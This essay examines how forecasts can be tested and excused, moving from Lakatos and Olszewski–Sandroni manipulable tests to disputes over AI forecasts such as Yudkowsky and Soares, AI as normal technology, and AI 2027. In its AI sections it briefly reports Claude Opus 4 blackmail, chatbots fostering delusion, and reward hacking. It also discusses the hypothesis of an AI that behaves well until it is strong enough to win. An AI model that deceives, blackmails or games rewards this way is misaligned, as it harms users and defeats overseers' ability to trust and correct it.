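Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and the researchers didn't find it. Evidence independent of the missing burst rules out the excuse that the instruments weren't sensitive enough, because the same places had responded strongly when the picture appeared, and other parts of the brain responded clearly when it vanished. Supporters of the theory have since published their own reading of the data, and they have some room to do so. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* judges the predictions new in Lakatos's sense but far from the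 core of either theory, because deriving a claim about brain signals from one about consciousness takes many auxiliary assumptions.

### Auditing an old record

Most forecasters never agreed to any terms, so a critic has to reconstruct them:

1. Collect every forecast as first published, with its date, including the ones nobody remembers. Forecasters' own summaries tend to leave out the duller failures.
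2. List each explanation the forecaster gave for a miss, when they gave it, and what they changed as a result.
3. Check whether anyone could have measured the supposed cause without using the miss itself.
4. Work out what else the explanation implied, and whether it happened.
5. Apply the explanation to the hits.

People usually skip the last step, checking the excuse against successful forecasts, because they rarely ask forecasters to explain a success. Suppose a forecaster blames a collapse in oil prices for an inflation forecast that was too high, but in another year oil prices collapsed just as far and the forecast was exactly right. By the forecaster's reasoning, that forecast should have been too high as well. Either something else pushed inflation up that year, or oil matters less than the excuse requires.

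A critic can also cheat by choosing which forecasters to audit. An unbiased forecaster has a one in 32 chance of missing in the same direction six times in a row. Among a hundred such forecasters, about three will have a record like that, and those are the ones a critic is likely to have heard of.

We can apply the procedure to the invented forecaster whose inflation forecasts were too high six years in a row. Suppose each forecast was an assumed trend rate of inflation plus an adjustment for unemployment, and after each miss the forecaster moved the trend by half the error.

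| Year | Assumed trend | Adjustment | Forecast | Outturn | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 0 | 3.0% | 2.4% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 2.70% | −0.70 | 2.0% | 1.6% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2.50% | 0 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.25% | −0.75 | 1.5% | 1.2% | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2.10% | +0.40 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1.85% | −1.35 | 0.5% | 0.4% | −0.1 |

The six revisions made the forecasts more accurate, although a convenient revision after every miss looks bad. If the forecaster had kept the trend at 3% and made the same adjustments, the errors would have averaged −1.0 instead of −0.4. An honest forecaster could also have produced this record. If the true trend falls by 0.2 points a year, the forecasts of someone who corrects half of each error will settle at about 0.4 points too high and stay there while the fall continues.

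The critic can also check whether the core claim made the forecasts more accurate by removing the adjustments for unemployment and keeping the rule for revising the trend. The average squared error then rises from 0.19 to 0.75. More than half of that difference comes from the sixth year, so the result isn't conclusive, but the moving trend didn't account for all of the forecasts' accuracy.

On these numbers alone, slow learning looks more likely than evasion, though other facts could change that. If the forecaster published the rule before the first year, they did not choose the size of the correction after each miss. Even without a published rule, a correction of exactly half every time suggests that they followed one, since someone improvising excuses would probably have varied the amount. A survey of the inflation people expect over ten years would provide separate evidence. If the adjustments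 were right, the actual results imply that the trend fell from 2.4% to about 1.75%, so a survey stuck at 3% would count against them. A forecaster who believed in the lower trend should also have cut their forecasts of pay and long-term interest rates.

The forecaster has never guessed too low, so the record can't show how they would respond. If inflation exceeds the next forecast and the forecaster calls it a one-off shock without revising the trend, there will be much more reason to suspect that the earlier revisions were biased.

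### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

An audit can catch someone who changes the story after a miss. Olszewski and Sandroni studied a forecaster who knows nothing but never has to change the story, because refutation hardly ever comes. In their urn example, an expert who names an impossible colour at random runs the same one in ten risk whatever the urn contains. The same trick works for an endless series of data, such as whether inflation rises or falls each year:

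1. The forecaster divides the future into blocks of eight years, nine years, ten years and so on.
2. For each block, the forecaster tosses a coin to pick one exact sequence of rises and falls, and announces that this sequence is impossible.
3. The resulting theory is always falsifiable in Popper's strict sense, since there is always another block to come with a forbidden sequence in it.
4. Eight years allow 256 sequences. Whatever inflation does, the chance that it follows the forbidden one is 1/256. For the next block it is 1/512, then 1/1,024, and all these chances together come to less than 1/128.

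If the fee is £1 and the penalty for being refuted is £100, the forecaster makes at least 21p on average. With a bigger penalty, the forecaster starts with a longer block.

Nobody would pay much for a theory like this, and any measure of restrictiveness would show how little it rules out. But demanding that experts rule out more doesn't solve the problem in the urn example. An expert who knows that all ten colours are equally common runs the same risk as someone who is guessing, so the guesser would accept any terms that the expert would.

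Tests of a long record have a similar weakness. Suppose a forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster starts with 50%, then says 100% whenever the total is below zero and 0% whenever it is above. The total never gets further than half a point from zero. After fifty questions, the average forecast is within one percentage point of the actual frequency, so the forecaster passes a test for average bias without knowing anything about the events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can almost always pass any test that relies only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way, and that seldom rejects a correct theory.

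### Remedies

One solution is to require the whole theory at the start, including forecasts of what inflation will do if unemployment falls to 3% or rises to 6%. Testers can then use all of these forecasts, including those for situations that never arise. This is a good reason to ask economists for their rule for revising u* as well as next year's number.

Requiring a whole theory in advance still isn't enough to expose an ignorant expert when time is short. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, showed that such an expert can pick any number of years in advance and be nearly sure of avoiding rejection for that long, under any test that seldom rejects a correct theory. The proof assumes that any blend of two allowed theories is also allowed. Testers can avoid the problem by banning some theories from the outset, at the risk of banning the true one.

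The contract that Olszewski and Sandroni designed to deter ignorant experts works differently. Suppose somebody observes one swan a year. The expert announces a theory about the swans' colours, and the tester picks a number of years large enough that, under the theory, the chance of seeing only white swans for at least that long and then one of another colour is less than 1%. The expert gets 10p immediately but loses £1 if that happens. Someone who knows the true odds expects to make at least 9p. Someone choosing theories at random can always imagine a run of white swans so long that, if a swan of another colour then appeared, they would lose the £1 with at least nine in ten of those theories.

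This deters only people who plan for the worst case, and a swindler may not worry much that the ten-thousandth swan will prove him wrong. In another paper, *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that an ignorant expert can fail in many more ways, though they did not claim that such an expert would probably fail it.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, argue that Popper's criterion regains some power if real experts can gather more information. The urn shows why this could help. Suppose the fee is £1 and the penalty £15. Someone guessing among ten colours loses 50p on average and should refuse the contract, and so should an expert who knows only that the colours are equally common. But if the expert can pay for a clue that cuts the risk of naming the wrong colour to 2%, the contract is worth 70p before the cost of the clue. The contract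 still won't deter every charlatan, because someone wrongly convinced that the urn contains no red balls will sign it.

In *Tractable Falsifiability* (2015), Ronen Gradwohl and Eran Shmaya propose that a theory should count as falsifiable only if, whenever the data contradict it, somebody can give a short proof of the contradiction. A white raven, for example, is a short proof against the theory that all ravens are black. But suppose a theory claims that a town's merchants belong to three secret clans and never trade within their own clan. A supporter can show that the trading records fit by producing one list of each clan's members, while a critic has to show that no possible list fits, and in a large town there may be no quick way to do that. Gradwohl and Shmaya found economic theories that are falsifiable in the ordinary sense but fail their stricter requirement. A forecaster with dozens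 of hidden variables can put critics in much the same position by inviting them to prove that no combination would have worked.

Testers can also compare experts instead of passing or failing each one alone. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) develops a test that compares two forecasters and can declare the result inconclusive. Tournaments also compare forecasters, by scoring their predictions. If the events were coin tosses, the forecaster who kept the running total near zero would have a Brier score of about 0.5, twice as bad as the score of a rival who said 50% every time.

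## Disputes over AI forecasts

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often accuse each other of making claims that no evidence could contradict. Some critics make this accusation against people who expect AI to kill everyone, and others make it against people who expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies can't choose what an AI wants. They think training makes a system act helpfully but also gives it strange preferences that nobody intended. In their view, these preferences do limited harm while the system is weak, but once it is more powerful than humanity, it will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants. They add that engineers can test their safety ideas only on weak systems,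 and that these ideas must then work the first time on a powerful one.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the argument because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They want the theory to have passed some test before superintelligence, though they don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares discount the available tests. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, in situations absent from its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They also argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them, and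 that Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly.

The two parts of this criticism conflict, because if everyday good behaviour counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. As Lakatos pointed out about Marxism, observation can refute one version of a theory and leave its core untouched. A version in which today's chatbots should already be plotting has failed, but the version in which they behave well until they are strong enough to win has not yet faced its main test. If Yudkowsky and Soares once held the first version, moving to the second would be evasion, and ruling out friendly chatbots would be a worse fault than not foreseeing them. But Barnett and colleagues don't quote a dated prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares that failed.

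In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of real AI systems behaving in ways they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts. The cases include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues argue that humans behave in these ways too, so the list supports "human drives" instead. But that theory is no easier to refute, since humans have tried almost every kind of bad behaviour. For example, some GPT and Claude models have drifted into mystical talk about spirals, which sounds alien, but many human mystics have talked the same way.

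### Good behaviour on both views

In a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that logical arguments about the future are evidence too. This is a fair defence. An AI that would lose a fight has no reason to start one, so a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would both behave well today.

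The defence limits how much incidents like the six can support Yudkowsky's theory. Under his own rule about conservation of expected evidence, they can support it only if their absence would have weakened it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if it is true and 80% if it is false. The incidents then raise the theory's probability to 53%, and their absence would have lowered it to 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", which is consistent with a small increase but not with treating the list as strong support.

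Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, which is sometimes true. Nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Physicists know this from measuring enormous numbers of such atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on an analogy with evolution, which produced creatures that love ice cream, an outcome nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can alter only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network, so the result should follow the training data much more closely. A forum reader countered that developers control those connections only through a fairly simple scoring rule, which they choose largely by trial and error.

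The disagreement has observable consequences. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control only in some circumstances and engineers keep finding and correcting faults. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that worked on weak systems to fail on strong ones. Researchers could apply the fixes developed for one model, unchanged, to its more capable successor and record how often they fail. A failure rate that rose with each generation would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues name no failure rate that would change their minds, and they found no testable prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book either. Even if the fixes kept working, Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the real danger starts at a level of capability no model has reached.

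Some people credit Yudkowsky's institute with having predicted "reward hacking", in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. One forum reader pointed out that researchers already knew about this problem. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. If the whole field could have made the same prediction, its success gives little reason to prefer one theory over another.

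Two readers tried to arrange a bet. An ordinary bet on doom is pointless because anyone who won by predicting doom couldn't spend the money. The sceptic therefore offered to pay the other reader $1,000 immediately. If nothing drastic had happened by the end of 2034, the other reader would pay back twice what the $1,000 would have been worth in a global share fund. Someone who discounts future money at the stock market's rate of return should accept only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that money will have stopped mattering by then. The two liked the structure but put off agreeing on the numbers. The bet would test when drastic change arrives more than whether it is disastrous, since extreme abundance would also make money worthless.

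### "AI as normal technology"

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguished between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, and expected the large economic and social effects to take decades. They gave no probabilities, but said they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

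Slow adoption could easily become this theory's u*. If AI gets much better and the economy hardly changes, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that adoption must be slow. If the economy changes a great deal, they can point out that they always counted electricity and the internet as normal. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that they stretch the label to systems nearly as general as a human mind.

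Surveys and company accounts can measure adoption separately from its effects, so it isn't a hidden variable. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4%. If that share doubles every year, it will reach 23% by the end of 2027. If it grows by three points a year, it will still be below 12% by then and won't reach 90% until the 2050s. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that using an assistant is not the same as reorganising a business around it, but they would then need to say how to measure the reorganisation.

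Narayanan and Kapoor have been careful about claiming credit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had come to favor their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model isn't much evidence against the thesis, so the evidence has to come from what people do with AI.

One of their 2025 predictions does concern ability. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They set no date, and even someone who knew the future could not judge the prediction without asking what "meaningfully" means. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a 2026 season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in which humans took the first two places and an AI came third. AFP reported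 that in September AI systems took the top two places. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from that summer, ten professionals and the ten best bots were practically level, as they had been in the spring.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two outcomes that could occur within a year or two. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off at or slightly above the best human forecasters. Otherwise AI will far surpass them, and the prediction will have failed however "meaningfully" is defined.

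### A search for disagreements

The best-known rival forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In July 2025, authors from both camps held a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that this is because both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, also accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this is evidence about what happens later. A few more uneventful years would therefore hardly help anyone choose between the two views.

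The joint essay gives a condition for failure, which is more than most forecasters offer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They add that their framework might survive a more gradual route to the same point, so they should say in advance how gradual it would have to be. Their opponents have also left themselves room. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop in 2 to 10 years. Taken literally, the absence of such a loop in the first two years is no evidence against the forecast, and the team need not concede until the tenth.

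All five authors also agreed that in early 2029 AIs would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. It also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems with a million-dollar reward, although formally validating the result could take several years. Someone could defend the forecast by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that the AI wasn't independent because people chose the problems. Both distinctions are sensible, but they would be more convincing if the authors had drawn them in 2025. The miss should count more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* authors said they agreed "only barely".

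Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. This is mostly consistent with the 2025 essay, which had already described normal technologies as potentially transformative. Their newer claim is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. Expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, so later results could refute the claim.

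It is less clear how a pass would affect Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis. They have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI automates AI research, but they could still point to other bottlenecks. Clinical trials, for example, take years however quickly AI designs a drug, and anyone can measure how long they take. The thesis would start to degenerate, in Lakatos's sense, if trials sped up, the predicted delay didn't shrink, and its defenders then found a new bottleneck to explain why. Publishing a list of the important bottlenecks now would make that much easier to spot.

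### Forecasts that someone has scored

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts included some he had made in August 2025 for LEAP, a panel that collects predictions about AI. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of difficult mathematics and programming. The "time horizon" is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

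| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

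Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were off by a little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, may have guessed too high on one question, AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, for which his median forecast was $225 billion. He correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, but so did Narayanan and Kapoor, so this result doesn't favour him over them.

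The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He called his estimate "woefully off" rather than defending it on the grounds that 7% events sometimes happen.

He gives two reasons for his errors, and readers can check both. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. The OBR made the same compromise on productivity, but its error ran in the opposite direction. He also did not appreciate that, on the curve these tests tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

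The doubling rule can't hold for high scores, since a score above 50% can't double, but odds have no upper limit. Todd's forecasts of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030 imply that the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem would double about every eight months. Between the end of 2025, when the score was 40%, and September 2026, the odds doubled about every two months. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since.

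Forecasters seem to predict AI technology better than its consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the technology of the mid-2020s with eerie accuracy but did much worse on its social effects. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, and few foresaw how attached users would become to AI companions.

### Moving the date

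When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, three of its authors, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The title used the year they thought most likely, which was earlier than any of their medians.

A shift of two to four years in seven months looks suspicious because the predicted dates moved later by more time than had passed. All three forecasters moved their dates in the same direction, but they share a model and much of their evidence, so this is closer to one revision than three. They also published the old dates beside the new ones, which someone trying to hide a miss would not do.

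In the joint essay, they explained the change in a single sentence, attributing it to events since April and improvements to their model. Nobody can check the first cause without knowing which events they meant. Later figures offer a partial check. Todd reports that things have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and at that pace an event it placed at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. But an average can hide slower progress in the most important area. In an earlier review, the team put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as predicted, and the scenario depends on that speed-up. The team could separate the two causes by running the April 2025 model again on later data, without the improvements. Whatever part of the delay remained would be due to events.
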